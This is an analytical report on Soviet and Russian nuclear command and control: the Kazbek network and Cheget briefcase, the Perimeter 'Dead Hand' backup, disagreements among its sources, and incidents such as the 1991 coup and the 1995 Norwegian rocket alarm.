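# Kazbek and the Cheget: automation in Soviet and Russian nuclear command

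## What Kazbek is and how a launch order would pass through it

Kazbek is the communications network through which the leaders of the Soviet Union, and now of Russia, would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It links the president, the minister of defense and the chief of the General Staff (the central military headquarters) to the command posts of the nuclear forces. Its best-known part is the Cheget, or "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal that travels with the president. The minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one too.

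The Cheget is a briefcase that transmits a coded message permitting the military to use nuclear weapons. It cannot fire a missile, although the press often calls it a nuclear button. The General Staff must then send its own launch order, and the missile forces launch the missiles.

Russia has never published an official description of how this works, and most of what outsiders know comes from a few people. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped build the command systems of the missile forces, explained them in *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003). Bruce Blair, an American analyst and former missile launch officer, wrote about Soviet command and control in the 1990s. Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, edited a reference book on the arsenal in 2001 and has been correcting parts of it since.

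These three sources are not independent, so where they agree, they may be repeating one another. The 2001 book's chapter on operations, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, includes a note on sources: "There is almost no information about the Russian command and control system." The same note credits Blair's 1995 book and Yarynich's articles for much of the description. Blair also headed the Washington institute that published Yarynich's book.

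### From sealed packets to Kazbek

At first, Soviet leaders controlled nuclear weapons by keeping them in storage. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), industry held the first bombs as components that specialized crews had to assemble. A directorate of the Ministry of Defense took over custody in 1958. Early missiles stood on duty without warheads. An order to use them would have gone out by ordinary cable or radio, with codes that the units checked against copies the General Staff had distributed in advance. The weapons had no blocking devices.

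Missiles in silos ended that arrangement in the second half of the 1960s. The missile crew now had custody of the warhead, which stayed on the missile around the clock, so the crew could carry out a launch order quickly once it arrived. But orders arrived slowly under Monolit, the command system that came before Kazbek. Officers who received a coded message had to cut open a sealed packet and use its contents to decode the message, and they struggled with the cutting because their hands shook.

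Meanwhile, the missile design bureaus were quarrelling over what to build and how the country would use it, a dispute that insiders called the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by recommending that the Soviet Union absorb an attack and then retaliate. That strategy required both missiles that could survive the attack and a command system that could still deliver an order afterwards. According to Podvig, the designers worked very deliberately and studied questions such as how many people should take part in the decision. Their target was to make an unauthorized launch about as probable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig's source for this was a 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. The interview doesn't establish whether the designers met their target.

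Kazbek and Krokus, the system that shows senior officials a missile attack warning, were developed between 1978 and 1983. Vladimir Semenikhin, who headed a Moscow institute for automated control equipment, led the design. Kazbek's portable terminal, the Cheget briefcase, is commonly said to have entered service in 1985, around the time Mikhail Gorbachev took office that March. Some accounts place the briefcase's development under Yuri Andropov, who led the country from November 1982 to February 1984, but a program begun in 1978 would have started under Leonid Brezhnev. Both could be right if the briefcase came late in the program. That would still leave the gap between the end of development in 1983 and entry into service in 1985 unexplained, and nobody has published the documents that would explain it.

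Most of the names come from the Caucasus. Kazbek and Cheget are mountains there, and Kavkaz is the Russian word for the region. The Kavkaz secure communications system connects a Cheget to Kazbek from wherever the president is and lets the leaders confer. Baksan terminals at the military command posts receive the leadership's authorization. Krokus terminals display the scale of a suspected attack and where the warheads would probably land. Writers use these names differently. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, applies "Kazbek" to the whole automated combat management system of the nuclear forces, not just the leaders' network.

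### One order, four stages

If satellites pick up what look like American missiles, a person or a system has to decide whether the alarm deserves the president's attention before anyone sends a command. Even this early step is quite automated. Podvig's 2025 paper includes a scale of alarms that runs from "a single target" through "a group of targets" to "a massive launch". According to the 2001 chapter, duty officers at the air defense and General Staff command posts would probably have to confirm a satellite alarm, but the signal might go to the top leadership automatically once the signs of attack passed a certain number.

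Ryabikhin, a former Soviet Air Force officer, describes an even smaller role for the operator. He says the designers of the satellite warning system originally planned a visual channel, through which a person would evaluate what the sensors detected, but later dropped it. They argued that highly qualified specialists write the algorithm and then verify and improve it over years, while the operator on duty has less training and is subject to emotion. By his account, the software raises the threat level by itself, but the operator can use a separate channel to argue that the warning is an error and should go no further.

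From here Yarynich divides the order into four stages.

The first is what he calls the preliminary command, which readies the command system without launching anything. Equipment switches the communication links from routine duty to combat mode so that later orders can get through. People have to judge whether the warning is credible enough to justify this, but they are not yet deciding whether to go to war.

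The next step is the permission command, which the leaders send through Kazbek using the briefcases. They talk over Kavkaz, look at the warning data and decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If they decide to, they send the authorization from their terminals and it appears on the Baksan terminals at the command posts. The equipment carries and authenticates the message but has no part in the decision.

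The third stage, the direct command, is the launch order itself. The General Staff prepares and sends this order, which contains the code that unblocks the weapons. The order can reach land-based missiles over Signal-A, an automated system that carries it from the General Staff to the launchers in under 30 seconds. Under Signal-A, the crews of the intermediate command posts can be mere observers who do not have to relay the order.

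In the last stage equipment in the launcher checks the code. If the code is right, the block comes off. Nobody decides anything here.

Not every launch requires a military crew to carry it out. *Strategic Command and Control*, a page the Federation of American Scientists compiled from 1990s material, describes two methods available to the General Staff. It can send the codes to the commanders of individual weapons, who carry out the launch procedure, or it can bypass the crews and launch land-based missiles remotely from command centers near Moscow and elsewhere. According to the 2001 chapter, relay stations pass the order and the codes to submarines and bombers, where people on board still have to act.

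Ryabikhin wrote in 2019 that a coming generation of equipment would allow orders to go directly to the launchers. That is odd if Signal-A could already do this decades earlier. He may have meant mobile launchers, or better equipment for the same job.

### Two meanings of "preliminary command"

Yarynich uses "preliminary command" for the readying step before the leadership has authorized anything, while Podvig uses it for an act of the leadership itself. In the 2001 chapter, only the supreme commander (the president in a military role) can issue it, and it connects every link of the command system so that a launch order could pass. In the 2025 paper, the leaders transmit it from their Chegets. Podvig writes that the combat systems are physically incapable of executing a launch order until they do.

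Podvig addresses the discrepancy in a footnote, where he equates his preliminary command with Yarynich's permission and direct commands combined. They don't quite match, because Yarynich's direct command launches missiles and Podvig says his preliminary command does not. He adds that, since it is not a launch order, the threshold for issuing it is "not prohibitively high". Yarynich's preliminary command seems closer to the higher readiness that, in Podvig's paper, the General Staff can probably order on its own in a crisis.

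Yarynich and Podvig also disagree about what the president decides by sending the permission command. In Yarynich's account, sending it approves the launch, whereas in Podvig's it arms the system and the president can still wait and decline to fire. Podvig's version of the command also gives a reserve command post conditional authority to launch if the leadership is lost. Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", is the backup system for that situation.

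Podvig's two accounts also differ. According to the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander could issue the launch order and the codes only after the early-warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal. Normally satellites had to detect the launches and radars had to confirm them. Because the satellites did not watch every possible launch site, radar data alone could be enough, but this required stricter criteria and longer tracking.

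According to the chapter, a first strike would still be possible with such a lock. With no attack to trigger the signal, the supreme commander and the minister of defense would order the central command post to generate it by hand. The lock therefore prevents one person from starting a nuclear war alone, but the two of them could do so together. Podvig's 2025 description of the launch procedure does not include the signal requirement, and a launch instead depends on the leadership's preliminary command.

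### Who has to agree

Ryabikhin gives the most definite rule, that the command posts have permission when they receive a code from at least two of the three briefcases. Podvig believes the conference call would have to include the president, the minister of defense and the chief of the General Staff, but he adds that there is no reliable information about who exactly must be on it. He is almost certain that the Soviet General Secretary could not order a launch alone.

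Official statements seem to contradict the two-terminal rule. Under the current nuclear doctrine, the president makes the decision, and TASS, the state news agency, has put it more strongly, writing that the president alone reserves the right to use nuclear weapons. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because the doctrine covers who has the legal power to decide, while the two-terminal rule, if it exists, covers what the equipment will accept. A president could have the sole right to decide and still need a second briefcase for the equipment to accept the order.

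The FAS page is harder to reconcile with the other sources. According to it, release authority could come from the president, the minister or the chief of the General Staff. The General Staff also holds the unlock and launch codes, and could start a missile attack "with or without the permission of political authorities". The sources disagree on whether the leaders' permission physically enables a launch or is only an order. If the system cannot carry a launch command until the leaders have acted, as Podvig maintains, then holding the codes is not enough. The 2001 chapter described this only as "probably" the case. No public document settles the question, which matters because, on the FAS account, the safeguard against a rogue General Staff is discipline.

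### Would Moscow wait for the explosions?

Launching on warning means firing on the evidence of sensors, before any enemy warhead has exploded. If Moscow planned to do this, the people on the Kavkaz call would have a few minutes to make an irreversible choice, which they could put off until they knew the attack was real if the plan was to wait.

For a long time, the standard view was that Moscow would launch on warning. According to the FAS page, the whole Soviet command system rested on this principle, Russia kept it, and the forces regularly practiced the procedures. The page put the time available to obtain release authority at about ten minutes. The 2001 chapter also treated a launch-on-warning strike as the main option in Soviet doctrine. Podvig still leaned toward this view in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), where he wrote that both superpowers had apparently thought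 the option worth its risks.

Podvig then changed his mind publicly in a post on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), where he translated notes that Khromov had written by hand in a copy of the Russian edition of the 2001 book. Khromov objected that the book followed American usage where Russian has three distinct terms. A *vstrechnyy udar* is a launch before the first impact, which English speakers call launch on warning. An *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* is a launch under attack, when some warheads have already landed and others are still coming. An *otvetnyy udar* is retaliation after riding out the attack. Western writers had often taken *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* to mean launch on warning, but by Khromov's definition, the order for it can go out only after the first nuclear explosions on the country's territory.

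Even launch under attack came late, in the early 1980s. To make it possible, the Soviet Union hardened missiles such as the R-36M2 to fly through a nuclear cloud. Khromov said this program cost about as much as building hardened silos had a decade earlier. The expense fits his account, because a country confident of firing before the first impact has less reason to pay for missiles that can launch through the explosions.

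Podvig's further reasons are that the Soviet Union had no radars near American territory and that its satellites could confirm an attack but could not add enough time for a decision. American missiles in the 1970s were also not accurate enough to destroy the silos. Soviet planners expected to lose most of their force and to retaliate anyway, and leaders who think this way are under little pressure to launch their missiles before losing them. In one document he cites, the assumption is that 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

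Podvig's case is good, though it rests on few people. His main evidence is Khromov's marginal notes. He supports them with Yarynich's book and observes that Khromov never contradicted the archival documents Podvig has seen. Podvig also concedes that the Soviet system technically allowed a true launch on warning, so waiting for explosions was a rule that people followed and could have dropped in a crisis.

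Podvig said in 2019 that "we don't really know" whether this still holds. Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian general and missile specialist, saw no reason to think either country had discarded any of the three types of strike he listed: first strike, launch on warning and retaliation. His English term may have the same translation problem that Khromov found in the 2001 book. Putin once described a scenario in an interview that sounded to Podvig like launch on warning, but Podvig doubted that it reflected the actual procedure, because the geography had not changed. The satellites have not helped much either. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces counted four working early-warning satellites in January 2024 and seems to have counted only three in 2025.

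### What the doctrines of 2020 and 2024 add

In June 2020 Putin signed a short document on nuclear deterrence, available in English as CNA's *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020). Bugos (2020) noted in *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy* that this was the first time Russia had gathered its policy on the subject in one public text. One of the document's conditions for possible nuclear use was that Russia had received reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way to Russia or its allies, even if none had exploded yet.

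A new version replaced it on 19 November 2024. This report uses the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's translation, *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024). The new version keeps the ballistic missile clause and adds a second warning clause covering a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons once they cross the Russian border. It also changes the threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack from a threat to the existence of the state to a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. A separate clause covers the command system, allowing Russia to use nuclear weapons after a strike on vital state or military sites if their disruption would undermine the response of its nuclear forces. The 1993 military doctrine already warned that an attack on the early-warning system could turn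 a conventional war nuclear.

Under the text, as in the technical accounts, the president decides, and the Ministry of Defense plans and implements measures through the General Staff.

Podvig accepts that the warning clauses clearly point to the possibility of a launch on sensor data alone, but not that they make it the preferred option, since Moscow may simply want an attacker to be unsure. The 2024 text gives him some support. It lists unpredictability about the scale, time and place of nuclear use as a principle of deterrence, and the clauses set out conditions under which use becomes possible without committing Russia to launch. A public doctrine of this kind is weak evidence of what duty officers have orders to do.

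### Repair and modernization

By the late 1990s the equipment was in poor shape. According to the FAS page, the communications systems for nuclear operations were typically five or more years overdue for an overhaul, some components were ten or more years past their design life, and the briefcases were falling into disrepair. The central system occasionally dropped into a neutral state in which it could not send commands. In January 1997 the defense minister, Igor Rodionov, wrote to President Boris Yeltsin that nobody could guarantee the reliability of the control systems. Other officials denied there was a problem.

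Funding recovered in the following decades. In December 2014 a new national command center for the armed forces replaced the General Staff's old central post, with a separate center inside it for the strategic nuclear forces. Ryabikhin reports that the land-based missile forces received a fourth generation of automated command equipment together with the Yars missile, and that the first elements of a fifth were due after 2016. The fifth generation is supposed to allow newer missiles to be retargeted in flight.

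Putin spoke unusually openly about the subject at a meeting in Sochi in November 2020. He said that an "absolutely secure" facility for controlling the nuclear forces was almost complete, as The Moscow Times (2020) reported. The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* described this as possibly a deep underground bunker. He also said that all control centers could now receive full information in real time, assess it and make "substantiated decisions", according to Interfax's *Putin praises high level of control elements of Russia's strategic nuclear forces*. The centers have staffs, so this need not mean that software decides anything. Putin wanted the equipment to stay as simple and reliable as a Kalashnikov rifle.

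A recent joint press investigation found that Russia had greatly expanded and modernized a command center inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026). Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, agreed that Russia had upgraded the site significantly, but saw nothing to suggest that the basic principles of Russian command and control had changed. One claim from the same investigation conflicts with his view. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, reported that a developer of Perimeter now says the modernized backup system can retaliate without a final human decision.

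## How Perimeter, the "Dead Hand", differs from Kazbek

Kazbek works only while the leaders are alive and can reach the command posts. A decapitation strike, an attack that killed them or cut their communications, would leave the surviving missiles without an order to fire. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to counter this threat. Khodorkovsky cites the view of Jeffrey Lewis, an American nonproliferation expert, that the leaders of such a hierarchical state always feared everything beneath them would collapse if they died.

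Perimeter itself is one of several backup communications channels. Podvig uses "Dead Hand" for the whole arrangement that lets a reserve command post order retaliation once the leadership is gone. Most writers use the two names interchangeably, so a claim about "Perimeter" may concern the communications rockets, the reserve command post or both.

The Soviet government ordered Perimeter's development in a decree of August 1974. A design bureau at the Leningrad Polytechnic worked on it while other engineers were building Kazbek, according to Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel whose account appears on the blog that published *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*. Flight tests ran from 1979 to March 1982, and a fuller trial followed on 13 November 1984. In that trial, according to *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009), a missile took off from the Kapustin Yar test range, and about forty minutes later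 an R-36M intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Perimeter went on combat duty in January 1985.

### How the order would get out

The sequence starts when the leaders, while they can still communicate, authorize a reserve command post to retaliate in their absence. According to the 2001 chapter *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, they would most probably do this when they issued the preliminary command, which, as Podvig uses the term, arms the system without firing anything.

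The crew then waits in a bunker hardened against nuclear attack. It can act only after equipment confirms that contact with the supreme commander is gone. In Podvig's 2025 paper, the crew must also have lost contact with the central command post of the General Staff. Finally, sensors must detect nuclear explosions on national territory from seismic signals and other effects. If the authorization, the loss of contact and the explosions coincide, the reserve post can order a launch using its own codes.

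If the sensors detect no explosion, the crew is not allowed to launch, however long Moscow stays silent. Yarynich also told Thompson (2009), writing for Wired, that if a bomb did go off but the line to the General Staff still worked, the system would wait. After perhaps 15 minutes to an hour without further signs of attack, it would shut down, because someone with the authority to retaliate was presumably still alive.

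Once the crew gives the order, command rockets take off with radio transmitters in place of warheads. They fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes. This is slow compared with Signal-A. The gap between the two launches in the 1984 test suggests that a distant missile might leave its silo about 40 minutes after the command rocket, although the testers may have added pauses.

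The first command rockets stood in silos. The mobile systems that followed were Gorn, which used the Pioneer missile, and Sirena, which used the Topol. A successor built on the newer Yars was due by 2025. Other backups included a command aircraft that would trail an antenna eight kilometers long.

### Does it fire by itself?

Many popular accounts describe Perimeter as fully automatic. Life.ru's *Автоматика Судного дня* ("Doomsday Automation", 2026), a Russian tabloid article, describes a "neural network" and a machine that strikes without an order. Neither Yarynich nor Podvig describes anything like this. Timoshenko, who is better informed than the tabloid, also writes that the system assessed the situation and made decisions independently. Thompson wrote that Perimeter's purpose was to guarantee "an automatic Soviet response", although his article ends by describing an officer in the bunker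 with a checklist.

Yarynich said that people in the protected command post make the final decision. Other insiders gave conflicting accounts when BDM, an American defense contractor, interviewed them in the early 1990s. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that Moscow had a system that, once switched on in a crisis, would automatically launch every missile in response to light, radioactivity and blast pressure. Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said the leadership had considered such a trigger but rejected it as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee adviser, said the Dead Hand was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s but not completely automatic.

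Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, said engineers designed an automatic version but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had advised against the same design that he later described as real.

A document from the time is better evidence than these recollections. In *Dr Strangelove meets reality*, Podvig (2006) published a 1985 memo by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry. Belyakov complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Under the proposal, the top leadership would switch the system on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Perimeter had entered service that January. If it had been fully automatic, an official in his position would hardly have kept asking for such a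 system.

The 2001 chapter describes an earlier plan for Perimeter. The supreme commander could activate the system at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would then launch automatically unless a stop order arrived within a set time. This would have guaranteed retaliation while leaving the leaders a chance to cancel after a false alarm. The planners dropped the plan because the countdown might be impossible to stop. In the version they deployed, a person at the central command post or a reserve post has to order the rockets to launch.

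Podvig's wording has shifted, however. In 2006 he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. In 2026 he wrote that the system could in principle run automatically after the preliminary command, and that this capability already existed in the 1980s. The statements are compatible if the first is about the rockets and the second is about the command post that controls them. He has maintained that the Soviet Union never operated the system in automatic mode. The memo is good evidence for that in 1985, but it doesn't cover later years.

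### The crew in the bunker and the crews at the silos

Some of the confusion arises because a missile can launch when its silo receives the broadcast, without its regimental crew doing anything. Both the 2001 chapter and Podvig's recent writing describe this automation, so it is fairly well attested. But it comes after somebody has ordered the command rockets to launch.

Blair once wrote that radio nodes near Moscow could launch almost the whole missile force "without human intervention". Podvig replied that Blair was mixing different aspects of the problem, since launching a missile without its crew's help has little to do with automating the decision to retaliate. The General Staff can also bypass the crews in an ordinary launch.

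There is less evidence on whether equipment could also bypass the crew in the bunker. Even if the crew has to take part, its degree of autonomy is unknown, according to Podvig. The officers might have orders to launch whenever the conditions hold, or they might have to judge the situation themselves. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do if he were alone in the bunker, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

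Podvig doubts that it matters much whether a person or a machine turns the key, because an officer who turns it whenever a red light comes on does the same job as a wire from the light to the lock. He worries more about automation earlier in the sequence, where computers assess the warning data and leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command. The comparison with a wire is convincing for an officer who follows the checklist but less so for one who might refuse, and Podvig himself cites cases in which Soviet operators used good judgment.

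| | Kazbek | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Carries the leaders' authorization to the command posts | Gets a launch order to surviving missiles when the leaders are dead or out of contact |
| When it is active | On duty at all times; an attack warning brings it into use | On duty in peacetime, but unable to launch until the leaders authorize it |
| Who starts it | Duty officers who alert the leaders, or the warning signal itself | The supreme commander |
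| What is automatic | Transmitting and authenticating the coded message | Detecting explosions and lost contact, broadcasting the order, launching silo missiles |
| Where people decide | The leaders authorize; the General Staff issues the launch order | The leaders authorize in advance; the bunker crew orders the command rockets to launch |

### Did Perimeter make a mistaken launch less likely?

Yarynich thought Perimeter reduced the pressure to launch before an attack was confirmed. Without a backup, a leader who waits to see whether a warning is real may die before giving the order, which is a strong reason to fire on sensor data alone. With Perimeter, the leader can switch the system on and wait, because the crew in the bunker can still retaliate if the warning is real. If it is false, no bombs explode and nothing launches.

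Yarynich told Thompson, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." Alexander Zheleznyakov, another Russian quoted in the article, said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads". Thompson concluded that the Soviets had built a system to deter themselves.

The argument fits Khromov's account of Soviet strategy, in which leaders planned to wait for explosions anyway. But Perimeter guarantees only that surviving forces can fire. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the missile forces' main staff, said in 2018 that by the time the system is working "we will already have few means remaining". A leader who could not accept losing most of the missiles would still face pressure to launch them early.

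Because the threshold for the preliminary command is low, a false alarm might leave Perimeter active in the middle of a crisis. Safety would then depend on the sensors, the communications links and a few officers.

RAND, an American research organization, examined three ways an inadvertent nuclear conflict might begin, including a sensor error that made the Dead Hand falsely indicate an attack. The error alone would not be enough, since the leaders must also have authorized retaliation and contact must have failed. But all three conditions might occur at once, because leaders would activate the system when tensions were high, and one large accidental explosion near Moscow could both disturb the seismic sensors and cut the communication lines.

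Even a real nuclear explosion might be an accident. Khromov told Podvig that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single detonation. Whether a bunker crew could make the same choice depends on how much discretion it has.

Others object to the delegation itself. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, wrote in 2009 that the system would put retaliation "in the hands of a single man inside of a hidden bunker". Other accounts describe three duty officers. Having three would make a rash act by one person less likely, but the decision would still pass to people cut off from anyone who could tell them what was happening. Even knowing that bombs had exploded and that Moscow was silent, they might not know who had attacked or whether the war was already over.

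The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, it similarly builds a doomsday machine but postpones the announcement, so the machine can't deter anyone. Western satellites watched Perimeter's 1984 trial, but according to Smith the trial was soon forgotten. Blair revealed the system publicly in 1993, eight years after it went on duty, with Yarynich as his source. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reported that James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, was still surprised to hear of it in 2009.

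A system the Americans had never heard of could not deter them. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov can reply that only Soviet leaders needed to know about it, since it was meant to restrain them. That answers the objection, but it doesn't explain why Moscow gave up the chance to discourage a decapitation strike as well. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States. He suspects an explanation might have failed anyway, since a 1982 Soviet promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons had met with considerable skepticism.

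### Is it still in service?

Timoshenko wrote that Perimeter came off combat duty in June 1995 under the START I arms treaty. He may have meant the original silo-based rockets, because later statements describe the system as active. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, then commander of the missile forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that it was operational. He is a more authoritative source than most because he was in charge of the system at the time.

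In an interview that Interfax relayed on 9 November 2018, Yesin said, "The 'Perimeter' system is functioning, and it is even improved." He had left the main staff in 1996, so he may have known of the improvements only secondhand. As the blog's author pointed out, he did not describe the sensors or how anyone would activate the system. He was also arguing that if the United States deployed missiles in Europe, Russia would have to give up its doctrine of retaliation and plan to strike first. That argument was stronger if Perimeter would have few missiles left to launch.

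Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, mentioned the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel with President Donald Trump at the end of July 2025. On 1 August Trump wrote that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response, without saying whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. Medvedev had the Cheget for four years as president and presumably knows much about the system, but his post was a taunt. It shows that a senior Russian politician considers the name useful as a threat, and that an American president was willing to respond with a threat of his own. Neither man's statements establish whether Perimeter was active or how much of it is automatic.

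The most specific recent claims come from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. According to The Insider, he wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation on experimental combat duty at the Kosvinsky site. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on combat duty in 2023. Khalin has written that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. A person makes the final decision in the automated mode, while the automatic mode requires no further decision from anyone once the leaders switch the system on.

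Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) traced purchases for the site between 2018 and 2024, including more than 600 kilometers of electric cable. These records are strong evidence of construction but weaker evidence of reactivation, because Podvig says nobody ever switched the system off, and a chronology of the site on a military unit's poster supports him. Khalin's articles are the best public evidence that an automatic mode exists today. They concern what the equipment can do, so they do not establish that Russia's leaders have ever selected that mode or would do so in a crisis.

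## What incidents and public appearances reveal

Nobody has ever used Kazbek to order a nuclear strike, so insiders' descriptions of it have never been tested in real use. The closest incidents came in 1991, when plotters cut Gorbachev off from his Cheget briefcase, and in 1995, when Yeltsin announced that he had used his. The older warning errors happened before the Cheget entered service, but they passed through the same General Staff command post that would send a launch order.

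### The briefcase in the August 1991 coup

The best-documented episode in Kazbek's history took place in August 1991, when senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev while he was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. The prosecutors who investigated them, Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov, later published a book with a chapter on the nuclear briefcase. In *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, Tsypkin (2004) translated long passages of it, including testimony from the officers on duty.

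Nine General Staff officers had come to Crimea with Gorbachev's terminal. Three at a time, two operators and a signals officer, stood a 24-hour watch in a guesthouse about 100 meters from his residence. The other six stayed at a military resort nearby, without a radio, television or telephone of their own.

At 16:32 on 18 August the watch lost its communications and the television went blank. The watch could still reach a government exchange by radio telephone, but was told only that there was "a breakdown", and after 17:00 the exchange stopped answering. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, sent for the watch commander, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov. He told Kirillov that the lines were supposed to be off and would stay off for 24 hours, and that the president knew about it. Kirillov then checked the direct line to the president and found that it was dead too.

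In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev commanded the General Staff division that enabled the president to control the nuclear forces. He heard about the break after 17:00. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had just heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee had taken power, and he realized that the break was deliberate.

Boldyrev's superior ordered him to bring the terminal and its crew back to Moscow, but he could not reach them by telephone until a deputy chairman of the KGB gave permission. Meanwhile, a border guard colonel had turned away the relief officers at the gate. They learned of the coup from a transistor radio he gave them.

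By 14:00 on 19 August the crew had left the residence with the equipment, and at 19:40 they flew to Moscow in the president's plane. The terminal was useless by then because somebody had erased its magnetic memory.

Witnesses disagreed about whether the Soviet Union could still have fired its missiles. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal from the central command post disabled the whole command system. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president's authorization. Tsypkin accepts Maslyukov's view and notes that Blair reached a similar conclusion.

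Boldyrev was closer to the equipment. His description also fits Podvig's view that the forces cannot carry out a launch order until the leaders have acted, but it is hard to reconcile with Ryabikhin's rule that codes from two of the three briefcases are enough. The minister of defense, Dmitri Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev, still had their briefcases, and both supported the coup. According to Tsypkin, who cites Yarynich, operators in Moscow deactivated those two terminals once Gorbachev's had vanished. If Boldyrev was right, the two terminals already could not work, and the operators may have deactivated them as a precaution or because they weren't sure of that.

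Maslyukov's commission supervised the defense industry, so he should have known what the industry had built. But he and Boldyrev may have had different situations in mind. Boldyrev was describing the normal chain, which runs through the leaders' terminals. Maslyukov was talking about retaliation, for which the General Staff may have had another route. Perimeter alone would not be that route, since by most accounts it too needs the leaders' authorization. So Boldyrev's testimony is the better evidence on Kazbek, but it can't rule out a way to bypass Kazbek. Both statements come from the same book.

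Gennady Yanaev, the vice president who nominally replaced Gorbachev, apparently never received a briefcase. According to Blair's description of Soviet succession rules, a backup Cheget assigned to him should have come into operation. Only the military could activate it, and Tsypkin found no evidence that they did. He thinks the officers in charge were in no hurry to give the symbol of state power to "a drunken clown" and then face revenge from Gorbachev or Boris Yeltsin, who was leading the resistance to the coup.

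The commanders of the missile forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed among themselves to stop the coup plotters from sending commands to the nuclear forces. The memoirs of the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, are part of the evidence that these men doubted the coup, but once it had failed, the commanders had a reason to say they had doubted it.

The barriers against a launch by one faction seem to have held, partly because of the equipment and partly because officers chose not to help. The president's connection to the system was much less secure. The KGB ran his communications and cut them easily, and the General Staff accepted this. Tsypkin calls this a political weakness, not a technical one, and Yeltsin's remedy was also political. He broke up the KGB. Vladimir Putin later returned several of the pieces to its main successor but left the leaders' bodyguards and communications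 in a separate service that answers only to the president.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway. It flew toward the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometers, where the Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk could detect it.

In the familiar version, given by FAS, radar operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A general on duty saw the alert on his Krokus terminal and sent it to the highest levels. He may have feared that even one warhead could cause a crippling electromagnetic pulse. For a few minutes the Russians thought an American submarine had fired at them, and the alert activated Yeltsin's briefcase.

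The suspicion was reasonable. Blair said in an interview for PBS Frontline's *Russian Roulette* that the Russian military always takes unidentified launches from the Norwegian or Barents Sea seriously because American Trident submarines sometimes patrol there.

"I indeed yesterday used for the first time my 'black' suitcase," Yeltsin said the next day, according to Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), a collection of Western and Russian accounts. He added that he had linked up instantly with the minister of defense and the generals, and that together they had tracked the rocket from beginning to end.

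David Hoffman of The Washington Post wrote in March 1998 that an alert had gone off on all three briefcases during the incident. Two days later a senator had the article printed in the Congressional Record (1998). Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control specialist, wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin had only minutes to decide. Cirincione believed senior officers had told Yeltsin he had to launch.

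Podvig doubts that anyone activated the terminals that day. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the next day. Podvig's source for the demonstration is a 2014 private message from Blair. The first news of the incident was an Interfax report, citing someone in the Ministry of Defense, that Russian missile defenses had intercepted the rocket. Russia had no such defenses in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

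Several people had reasons to exaggerate the incident. Within two days, the newspaper Kommersant suggested that Yeltsin was using the rocket to remind the West of his "half-forgotten" briefcase while the war in Chechnya was making the Russian army look weak. In 1997 Izvestia reported that officials had been considering a plan to put missile defense under the commander of the missile forces, and that the incident let the officers who would lose their independence show Yeltsin how much he needed them.

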